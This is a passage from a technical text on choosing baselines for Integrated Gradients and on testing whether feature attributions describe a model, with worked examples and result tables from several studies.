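Categorical features need more care. One-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere, so a row of zeros means no category. Suppose one model starts from a price of 10 and adds 1, 3 or 2 for a house in the north, south or west, while another starts from 0 and adds 11, 13 or 12. Both predict the same price for every real house, but with a zero baseline, "south" gets an attribution of 3 in the first model and 13 in the second. We can't use data to determine which is right, because every house has a location.

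If each area has a third of the houses and the baseline is the average row, the attributions for the three location columns sum to 1 in both models. The individual attributions still differ between the models, so an analyst should report their sum as a single attribution for location. Hentschel groups categories this way in a study of house prices.

### Mean, blur, noise and maximum distance

Four common alternatives to zero each use a single input as the baseline, so they cost the same as ordinary IG.

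The data mean is x′ = (1/n) Σⱼ x⁽ʲ⁾, the average of n training inputs. It suits questions about how a case differs from the average, but it may not resemble any real case. Higgs and colleagues warn that this is common when there are many features, and may be a problem if the model was never trained on such an input. The output at the average input can also differ from the average output. For example, if x is −1 or 1 with equal probability and F(x) = x², the average input is 0, where the output is 0, but the average output is 1.

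A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, x′ = G_σ ∗ x, where σ sets the width of the blur. This removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour. For a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a three-pixel average gives 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1. Only the two pixels at the edge change, so only they can get a nonzero attribution. If a classifier recognised an object by the colour of a large smooth patch, the attribution map would therefore be misleading.

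A noise baseline draws each pixel at random, either uniformly from the valid range or from a normal distribution centred on the pixel's value in the image. Some pixels will land near their original values by chance and get almost no attribution. Averaging over many draws corrects for this, but if the noise is centred on the image and the model is linear, the average attribution of every feature is zero (apart from the effect of clipping pixels to the valid range), because each baseline value is as likely to be above the input as below it.

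The maximum distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further away. On a scale from 0 to 1, x′ᵢ is 1 if xᵢ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every pixel differs from its baseline value by at least half the range, so none gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. But the baseline is a high-contrast negative of the image that keeps its outlines, so it doesn't represent missing information.

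The choice among such baselines can matter as much as the choice of path. Kim and colleagues repeated their insertion and removal test, in which higher is better, with three baselines on 500 photographs and the ResNet18 classifier:

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

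Starting from a blurred image instead of zero nearly doubled ordinary IG's score and reduced Spectral IG's advantage from 0.189 to 0.010. Much of Spectral IG's lead in the earlier comparison could therefore have come from the weak zero baseline.

These tests can favour a baseline that resembles the way they remove pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* replaced the top-ranked pixels of 1,000 images with average or blurred values. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also used blurring.

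### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages IG over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

When IG is averaged over several baselines, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over those baselines. For example, take F = x² at x = 3, with baselines of 0 and 2 equally likely. IG gives 9 from the baseline of 0 and 5 from the baseline of 2, so the average is 7. IG from the mean baseline of 1 gives 8. In a linear model, averaging over the baselines gives the same attributions as using their mean.

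Averaging over baselines helps with vanishing features because a pixel that matches one baseline will usually differ from others. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses altered handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the class, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on them relied heavily on the corner, and Expected Gradients showed that it did. With a black baseline, the corner would get zero attribution in every picture of a 0, even though a black corner is evidence that the digit is a 0.

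The drawback is computation, since running 50 steps from each of 200 baselines takes 10,000 gradients per example. Software therefore usually draws one baseline and one value of α for each gradient and averages the results, often over several hundred draws. This takes less computation but gives noisier results. In the x² example, a draw with baseline 0 and α = 0.9 gives 3 × 5.4 = 16.2, and one with baseline 2 and α = 0.1 gives 1 × 4.2 = 4.2. Their average is 10.2, well above the correct 7. With the same number of gradients, Expected Gradients is further from completeness than IG with a single baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* cites the computation required as a reason for seeking an alternative.

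### Baselines from a contrast class

An analyst can also restrict the baselines to one group. Hentschel suggests using accepted applications as baselines to explain why a bank's model rejected an application rather than accepting it. The formula and the amount of computation are the same as for Expected Gradients, but D contains only examples from the contrast class.

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in particle physics. They simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, together with ten known background processes that leave similar traces. They used half of about a million simulated events to train a small network to separate the signal from the background. Its inputs were quantities such as momenta, masses and the distances between particles.

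Bardhan and colleagues objected to a zero vector as the baseline because some features can't be zero, and for others zero is informative. An angle of 0, for example, is a specific direction. A vector of zeros also doesn't generally correspond to any physical object.

They compared IG from a zero baseline with IG averaged over baselines taken from background events. They drew about 20 events from each background process, 200 in all, and computed IG from each one for 5,000 signal events, a total of one million integrals. One average weighted the processes equally, and the other weighted them by how often they occur in real collisions. They then averaged over the signal events to rank the features for each baseline.

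All three rankings put the total transverse momentum first, as expected for heavy particles. The zero baseline's top features did not include the momentum of the lepton (an electron or similar particle) or the missing energy, although physicists would expect both to be high in signal events. The zero baseline and the equal-weight average both ranked some jet masses highly, even though these barely separate signal from background. The weighted average ranked them much lower.

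Bardhan and colleagues also retrained the network on only the top k features from each ranking. Both background averages gave higher accuracy than the zero baseline until k reached about 15, and performance levelled off at around 12 features. The weighted average was only slightly better than the equal-weight one. When they removed features instead, they found no clear pattern, mostly because many features carried overlapping information.

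This is good evidence that background events are a better baseline for choosing features that distinguish signal from background. It is weaker evidence about what the original network did, since retraining measures how informative the features are to a new network. The test also somewhat favours the background baseline, because both compare signal with background. The experiment covers one simulated search and one type of network.

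### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Another approach is to define missing information by the model's output. Tan proposes the input at which a classifier is least certain:

x′ = argmaxₓ H(softmax(z(x))), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

Here z(x) is the list of logits. The entropy H is highest when every class has the same probability. Gradient ascent finds the input once per model, and the same input can then be the baseline for every example. Tan noticed that the entropy of some networks peaks near an input of zero, which could explain why a zero baseline sometimes works. In other networks the peak was far from zero, and the best baselines had shifted towards it.

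Tan scored baselines by replacing the pixels with positive attributions and measuring how much less certain the network became. Higher is better.

| Baseline | Simple network, digits | Convolutional network, digits | ResNet18, small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
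| Maximum entropy, same value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, pixels free | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The maximum entropy baselines did well, but neither was best on all three networks. The replacement pixels also came from the maximum entropy input, which may have favored these baselines. People make adversarial images by searching freely for an input that produces a chosen output, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using such images as baselines. Requiring all pixels to have the same value reduces the risk that the search for a maximum entropy baseline finds one.

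Equal probabilities aren't always neutral either. If 1 per cent of card payments are fraudulent, a payment with a 50 per cent probability of fraud is highly suspicious. Hentschel defines the neutral prediction as the one a model would make without information about the case. For regression this is the average outcome F₀, and for classification it is the overall class frequencies.

Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction F₀, so Hentschel's Canonical Integrated Gradients averages IG over many baselines, which are real examples with predictions close to F₀. Each training example gets a weight proportional to exp(−½((F(xⱼ) − F₀)/τ)²), where τ sets how quickly the weight falls as the prediction moves away from F₀. A small adjustment then makes the weighted average prediction exactly F₀.

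Hentschel illustrates the method with F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input is 1. The following attributions for the point (3, 1), where the output is 5, follow from Hentschel's formulas:

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected Gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |
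| Neutral inputs | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The mean input gives a different total because its prediction isn't neutral. Expected Gradients gives the same total as the neutral inputs but divides it differently, since x₂ averages 0 in the whole dataset but about 0.44 among inputs with a neutral prediction.

On real data, the choice of baseline often changed individual explanations. The neutral baselines and Expected Gradients agreed on the most important pixel in 55 per cent of 540 small images of digits. A black baseline typically shared two or three of its top five pixels with the neutral baselines. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, switching from neutral baselines to Expected Gradients or the mean input changed the top feature for 17 to 20 per cent of houses, although the average rankings were almost identical. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with 123 neutral baselines and 18.7 seconds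 using Expected Gradients with 1,000 baselines.

A large house in a cheap area may have an average predicted price because two strong effects cancel, so Hentschel goes too far in describing neutral inputs as ones that the model treats as uninformative. When the other methods differ from the neutral one, they are only making a different comparison, though Hentschel calls them biased.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) chooses both the reference and the path in the space of predicted probabilities. The reference gives every class the same probability. Taking the square root of each probability turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and the path is the shortest arc between the model's prediction and the reference. For two classes, the arc from near certainty, (1, 0), to (0.5, 0.5) covers 45 degrees. Halfway along, the square roots are 0.924 and 0.383, so the probabilities are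 0.854 and 0.146. The midpoint of a straight line between the same two pairs of probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25.

The method then changes the image in small steps so that its predictions roughly follow the arc, and adds up the gradients of the class's logit along the way. Each step requires solving a large system of equations. A version called FRInGe-B needs less computation because it only distinguishes the chosen class from all the others.

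Martino and Tschiatschek tested both on six image classifiers. The results for ResNet18 include Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence as pixels are added:

| Method | MAS, higher is better | Adding pixels, higher is better | Removing pixels, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
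| Blur IG | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.095 |

On the MAS measure, FRInGe beat all ten existing methods on five of the six classifiers. Blur IG did best among the existing methods on the other two measures, perhaps because the tests also blurred the pixels. FRInGe did worse without the terms that keep the changes to the image smooth, so the gains don't come from the path alone.

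FRInGe still needs a baseline image. Its search ends at a different one for each example, and the attributions add up to the change in the logit between that baseline and the input, even if the model's prediction for the baseline never quite reaches equal probabilities. The baseline also depends on the smoothing and step limits. Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method only on images and say that other data would need separate validation.

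### Matching the baseline to the question

An analyst can start by completing the sentence "Why this output rather than …?" and then choose inputs that represent the ending.

| Question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Why this output rather than the output for a blank image? | Black, if no important part of the image is black |
| Which fine details matter, given the broad shapes and colours? | Blurred copy of the image |
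| Why this output rather than the output for an average input? | Data mean |
| Why this output rather than the average output? | Expected Gradients over the data |
| Why was this loan rejected rather than accepted? | Accepted applications |
| Why this prediction rather than the one made without information about the case? | Real examples with a neutral prediction |
| Why this class rather than no preference among classes? | Maximum entropy input, or FRInGe |
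| Which words matter, compared with hidden words? | Mask tokens, if the model learned to use them |

More than one baseline is often defensible, so it is worth repeating the analysis with a second one and reporting which features change rank. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) takes this approach with recordings of brain activity from a study of depression. It runs IG from a flat signal of zeros and from random noise that matches the training data's mean and variance but not its patterns over time.

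A comparison of two baselines should use the same model, output and examples, with enough steps in each run for the attributions to converge. Suppose F = 3u + 2v + w, the input is (4, 5, 1) and the average values are (3, 1, 0). The attributions to u, v and w are 12, 10 and 1 with a zero baseline, and 3, 8 and 1 with the average as the baseline. The input w ranks last in both cases, but u ranks above v only with the zero baseline.

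## Testing whether an attribution describes the model

Two rankings made with different baselines can both be correct, but a ranking can also fail to describe the model. The completeness check won't detect this, since even attributions for a network with random weights pass it. Researchers test for this by randomising the weights, removing the top-ranked features, retraining the model without them, or applying the method to a model whose logic they already know.

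### Randomising the weights

If an attribution describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute attributions for a set of images on the trained network.
2. Give the top layer random weights and compute the attributions again.
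3. Continue downwards until every layer has random weights.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attributions are to the original ones.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its attributions match those of a properly trained network, the attributions can't explain how images relate to labels.

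In these early experiments, on Inception v3 and smaller networks for images of digits and clothing, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random, so it can't help find errors in what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model.

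The result for IG depended on the signs. Without them, the maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of layers had random weights, and a bird in one photograph remained visible. With the signs kept, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with three pixels and a zero baseline shows how this can happen:

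| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Trained weight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random weight | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| IG, trained model | 2 | 10 | 300 |
| IG, random model | −1 | 30 | −200 |

When the signs of the attributions are ignored, IG ranks the pixels in the same order for both models (a rank correlation of 1), because the pixel values differ far more than the weights do. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.5. The gradients are the weights themselves, and their rank correlation is −0.5 even when signs are ignored.

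The role of signs was already in dispute. A preliminary paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), claimed that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this finding to an analysis that ignored the signs of the attributions and, for IG, included pixels that get zero attribution from any network because they equal the baseline. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the two networks' IG attributions.

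An analyst should therefore exclude features that equal their baseline values, and test the scores in the same form the ranking will use, without signs if the ranking will drop them. In the three-pixel example, a ranking by unsigned scores would mostly reflect the size of the inputs, and a test on signed scores would not detect this.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that attributions should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One of their objections concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. One factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

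(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.9 score 0.90, and two unrelated maps score 0.005. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Raw gradients are noisy, which could explain part of their success in this test.

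They also object that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it, so a faithful method should give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the logits before and after were often clearly correlated, so faithful attributions should stay similar too.

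Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring parts of each image and checking whether the output changed as the attributions implied. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient × input and IG. This is the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Both results could be right, because guided backpropagation may outline edges whatever the weights are, and the trained classifier may use edges.

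Randomisation is therefore most useful for detecting complete failure. If the scores stay the same when every weight is random, they don't describe what the model learned, but a change doesn't show that they are accurate, because they may still be noise.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test checks whether the top-ranked features affect the trained model's output. The analyst sorts the features of one example by attribution, replaces the first with a neutral value such as its mean, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and records the output each time. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature at its neutral value and restores the features in the same order, so the output rises quickly if the ranking is good.

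The deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results for the same attributions. Suppose F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. The output is 1 as long as either feature is 1, and IG gives each feature 0.5. In the deletion test, deleting a leaves the output at 1, and deleting b as well lowers it to 0. In the insertion test, restoring a alone raises the output from 0 to 1. The ranking therefore looks poor in the deletion test and excellent in the insertion test, although the attributions divide the output fairly.

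Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in most training sets, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change for that reason alone. The choice of neutral value also matters. In the earlier comparison, blurred baselines did especially well when the test blurred the pixels.

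In weather data, physical laws relate the features to one another, so changing one alone can produce a physically impossible state of the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together. The same approach makes sense for a table with related columns, such as a person's height, weight and body mass index.

Deletion does have the advantage of testing the model that the analyst wants to explain. If replacing the top feature with several plausible values never changes the output, then the model's output for that example isn't sensitive to changes in that feature alone, at least over those values. The feature can still have a large attribution, as *a* did in the example above.

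### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, which avoids evaluating a network on inputs unlike its training data. The tester computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of each image's pixels with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels carried information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones. The paper averages results over five networks for each method and share of pixels, because accuracy varies between training runs.

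This retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods with five different fractions of the pixels and three repeats, which required training 120 networks. It therefore used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, rather than ImageNet.

IG did badly in these older tests. The 2019 paper found that it identified important pixels poorly, despite satisfying its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, also on CIFAR-10, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels ranked highest by IG were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and the paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their score to about Grad-CAM's level. A likely reason is that a network can fill in a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours,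 but not a whole missing patch.

Accuracy can also stay high because other features contain the same information. Suppose two columns of a table, a and b, are always identical, and the model computes F = a. IG correctly assigns b zero attribution. After an analyst removes a and retrains, the new model can use b instead and lose no accuracy, so a would look unimportant under ROAR. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives this as a possible explanation for its ROAR results, since combinations of other variables could replace most of the variables in its data.

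In ROAR, accuracy can also stay high after useful pixels are removed if the gaps themselves reveal the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) discusses mutual information, a measure of how much the altered images still reveal about their classes, as a stand-in for the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. This measure includes information from the positions of the gaps. If a method perfectly marks the strokes of a handwritten 7, painting them over leaves a gap in the shape of a 7, and the new network can learn to recognise the digit from the gap. Removing the same columns from every row of a table avoids this problem.

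*GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion tests measure one particular model, while ROAR measures a series of newly trained models and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The retraining test in the particle physics study had the same limitation.

### Models with known logic

When an attribution differs from what an expert expects, either the attribution or the trained model could be at fault. For example, a chemist may expect a model to recognise a toxic group of atoms, but the model may have learned a shortcut that the attribution correctly reveals. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid this ambiguity by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, which pass numerical messages between bonded atoms, each designed to detect a particular group of atoms called a motif. They tested each network on more than five million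 molecules without its motif, as well as on molecules that contain it, and found no errors. A correct attribution should therefore rank the motif's atoms above all the others.

The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen other atom in the same molecule. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative output rules. The maximum rule returns the highest motif score of any atom. The capped rule combines the atoms' scores so that the output is 1 if the motif appears anywhere. The average scores over the 14 networks were:

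| Method | Maximum rule | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

For one atom with score p, the capped rule is 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the saturation function from earlier. Once the motif is present, plain gradients and gradient × input are therefore zero for every atom, but IG can still give different atoms different attributions. Under the maximum rule, gradients reach only one copy of the motif, so any other copies in the same molecule get no attribution.

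IG still made mistakes under the capped rule. For one motif, it ranked at least one pair of atoms in the wrong order in about 15 per cent of the molecules. For another, it failed on two molecules. In one of these, a carbon outside the motif ranked above some of the atoms in it. Changing that carbon alone never affected the output. But IG scales all the atoms up together from zero, and for a short part of the way, increasing the carbon's input moved the network closer to its threshold. IG included those gradients in the carbon's score.

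We can reproduce this with two features, a and c, that are always 0 or 1 in real data. Let F = f(a(1 + c)), where f is the saturation function. F equals a for every real input, so c never affects the output. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a larger c makes the output reach 1 sooner. At fraction t of the line, the output is t(1 + t), which reaches 1 at t = 0.618. The slope for c up to that point is t, so c gets an attribution of 0.618²/2 = 0.19, and a gets the remaining 0.81.

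Matuszek and colleagues made this problem much worse by rebuilding the network for one motif with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The rebuilt network made the same predictions for real molecules, but the share of molecules with a perfect IG ranking fell from 100 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a high average can hide small errors in almost every molecule. The two networks give different outputs for the partly scaled molecules along IG's path, so this result doesn't violate implementation invariance. But two models that behave identically on all real data can still get different IG rankings.

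These results show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. The test also suited IG because these networks have a natural baseline, which many applications lack. A vector of zeros removes an atom from the network and guarantees an output of 0.

Higgs and colleagues used known equations instead of known weights. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system 0.25 time units ahead, then computed the true slopes of that forecast from the equations. These slopes served as the reference for plain gradients. For gradient × input and IG, they computed the references by putting the true slopes into each method's formula.

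Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Except for the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, the sizes of a method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference. Between sensitivities and contributions, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. An analyst who judged IG against true slopes would therefore have concluded that it worked badly, even though IG estimates contributions rather than slopes. The signs of the scores were less informative, because they agreed in 65 to 76 per cent of cases even with the wrong type of reference.

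Unlike WOMBAT, this experiment tests the network and the attribution method together. A plain gradient is by definition the network's slope, so any difference from the true slope comes from the network. Accurate forecasts could go with poor attributions partly because small differences in the starting state barely grow in the stable parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. In the unstable parts, the forecasts were worse but the slopes were closer to the true ones.

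### The impossibility theorem

IG did better than plain gradients on the molecules because the question was which atoms the prediction relied on. Plain gradients are better for predicting what happens if a feature changes slightly. Suppose F depends on one feature x, starts at 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1.5, and then falls with a slope of −1. At x = 2 the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, IG gives x an attribution of +1, yet raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output to 0.9.

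Two other models show that the attribution contains no reliable information about the slope:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG at 2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to x = 1.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3 − x | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but their outputs move in opposite directions. The first and third models are identical near x = 2, but their attributions have opposite signs.

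In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint 2022, published 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem. They treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide between two claims about how the model behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user sees only the attributions and decides by applying some rule to them.

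They judge the rule by two probabilities. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity, in its statistical sense, is the probability of accepting the second claim when that one is true. Each is the lowest value over all the models that fit the claim. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the second claim gives 0 and 1. Both strategies reach the limit without looking at the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

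The theorem applies to any method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, which includes IG and SHAP. Its form of linearity says that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
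- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The proof uses models that depend on one feature, like those in the table. For these models, completeness forces that feature's attribution to equal F(x) − F(x′), whichever method the user chooses. For any behaviour near x and any given attribution, a rich class contains a model that behaves that way and whose output at the baseline produces that attribution. The class therefore contains one model that fits the first claim and another that fits the second, both with the same attribution. Because the attributions are the same, the user's rule accepts the second claim with the same probability, q, for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at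 most q.

This worst-case result means that every rule fails on some models, but it does not imply that IG's sign is wrong half the time in the networks people actually train. To study the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

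They then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and the ages of abalone (a shellfish), and three were sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the output to get the correct answers to two questions:

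- Recourse: would raising the feature give a higher output, on average, than lowering it?
- Spurious features: does the output change unusually strongly when the feature moves? A user might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray.

IG and SHAP were close to random guessing on both questions in almost all the experiments. IG usually did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but was often near chance with either. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the example, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. None of the methods did much better than chance on images, where the features were single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to describe their behavior over a wider range of inputs.

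The theorem doesn't show that IG divides the output badly. Both questions in the experiments were about the effects of small changes from the current value, which IG isn't defined to measure. In the one-feature example, the attribution of +1 is the correct increase in output when x moves from 0 to 2.

The theorem does rule out some common uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. At x = 3 in the one-feature example, the output has returned to 0, so the attribution is 0, but the slope is −1. A feature with zero attribution can therefore have a strong effect, and a positive attribution is not a reason to increase the feature's value.

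Plain gradients are also incomplete, because they describe the model's response only to small changes in the input. At x = 1.4 the slope is +1, but raising x to 2 lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether raising x from 2 to 2.1 would help, for example, a user can run the model at both values and compare the outputs. To check whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the user can run it at random values within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the model's slope is never steeper than L, then n random values detect such a change with a probability of at least

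1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five values give a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, roughly 20,000 runs of the model are needed for a detection probability above 90 per cent. Checking the ten pixels one at a time would take far fewer runs, but could miss an effect that appears only when several change at once.

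## Averaging attributions into a global ranking

Running an attribution method over a dataset produces a table with one row per example and one column per feature. To rank the features, an analyst reduces each column to a single number. Several formulas do this, and they can rank different features first even for the same attributions.

### When an average makes sense

Averaging a column makes sense only if feature i means the same thing in every example. The columns of a data table usually meet this condition, though an "income" column would not if some branches of a bank recorded it monthly and others yearly. Medical scans meet it once software has aligned them to a common template, so that a given position is the same part of the body in every patient.

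Raw pixels in ordinary photographs don't represent the same thing from one picture to the next. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in another, so its average attribution gives little information about ears or sky. An analyst can instead add up the attributions within named regions of each photograph, such as "sky" or "road", and average those totals across photographs.

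*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) ranks both the channels of a recording, such as the separate sensors on a machine, and its individual time points. A sensor is the same in every recording, but the 200th time point is comparable across recordings only if they all start at the same kind of event.

In text, the seventh word may be "great" in one review and "the" in another, so averaging attribution scores by position is meaningless. The analyst has to pool the scores from every occurrence of each word. This can still mix meanings, because the scores for "bank" would combine uses about rivers with uses about loans.

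### Six rules and a model with four features

Let aⱼᵢ be the attribution of feature i on example j, and let n be the number of examples. The common rules are:

- The signed mean, (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ, lets positive and negative attributions cancel.
- The absolute value of the signed mean, |(1/n) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ|, ranks features by how far they shift the average output in either direction.
- The mean absolute attribution, (1/n) Σⱼ |aⱼᵢ|, measures how much a feature moves the output on average, whatever the direction.
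- The root-mean-square (RMS) attribution, √((1/n) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ²), also ignores direction but gives rare large values more weight.
- The normalised mean, (1/n) Σⱼ (|aⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |aⱼₖ|), divides each example's absolute attributions by their total, so that every example counts equally.
- Per-class averages apply one of these rules to each class separately.

We can compare them on the model F = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ + 20x₄. In the data, x₁ is always 1, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ is 1 in 1 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. The features are independent.

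With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ an attribution of 1 in every example and x₄ an attribution of 20 whenever x₄ is 1. It splits the product term equally, so x₂ and x₃ each get 1.5 when their signs match and −1.5 when they differ.

| Baseline | Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Signed mean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Zero | Mean absolute | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Zero | RMS | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
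| Zero | Normalised mean | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Expected Gradients | Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients | Mean absolute | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Expected Gradients | RMS | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 |

With a zero baseline, the signed mean puts x₁ first because x₁ accounts for most of the rise in average output above the output at the baseline. The mean absolute puts x₂ and x₃ first because they move the output most on average. RMS puts x₄ first because x₄ rarely matters, but when it does, it matters more than everything else combined. All three are correct summaries of the same attributions. RMS could be the right choice for a bank looking for rare, very large losses.

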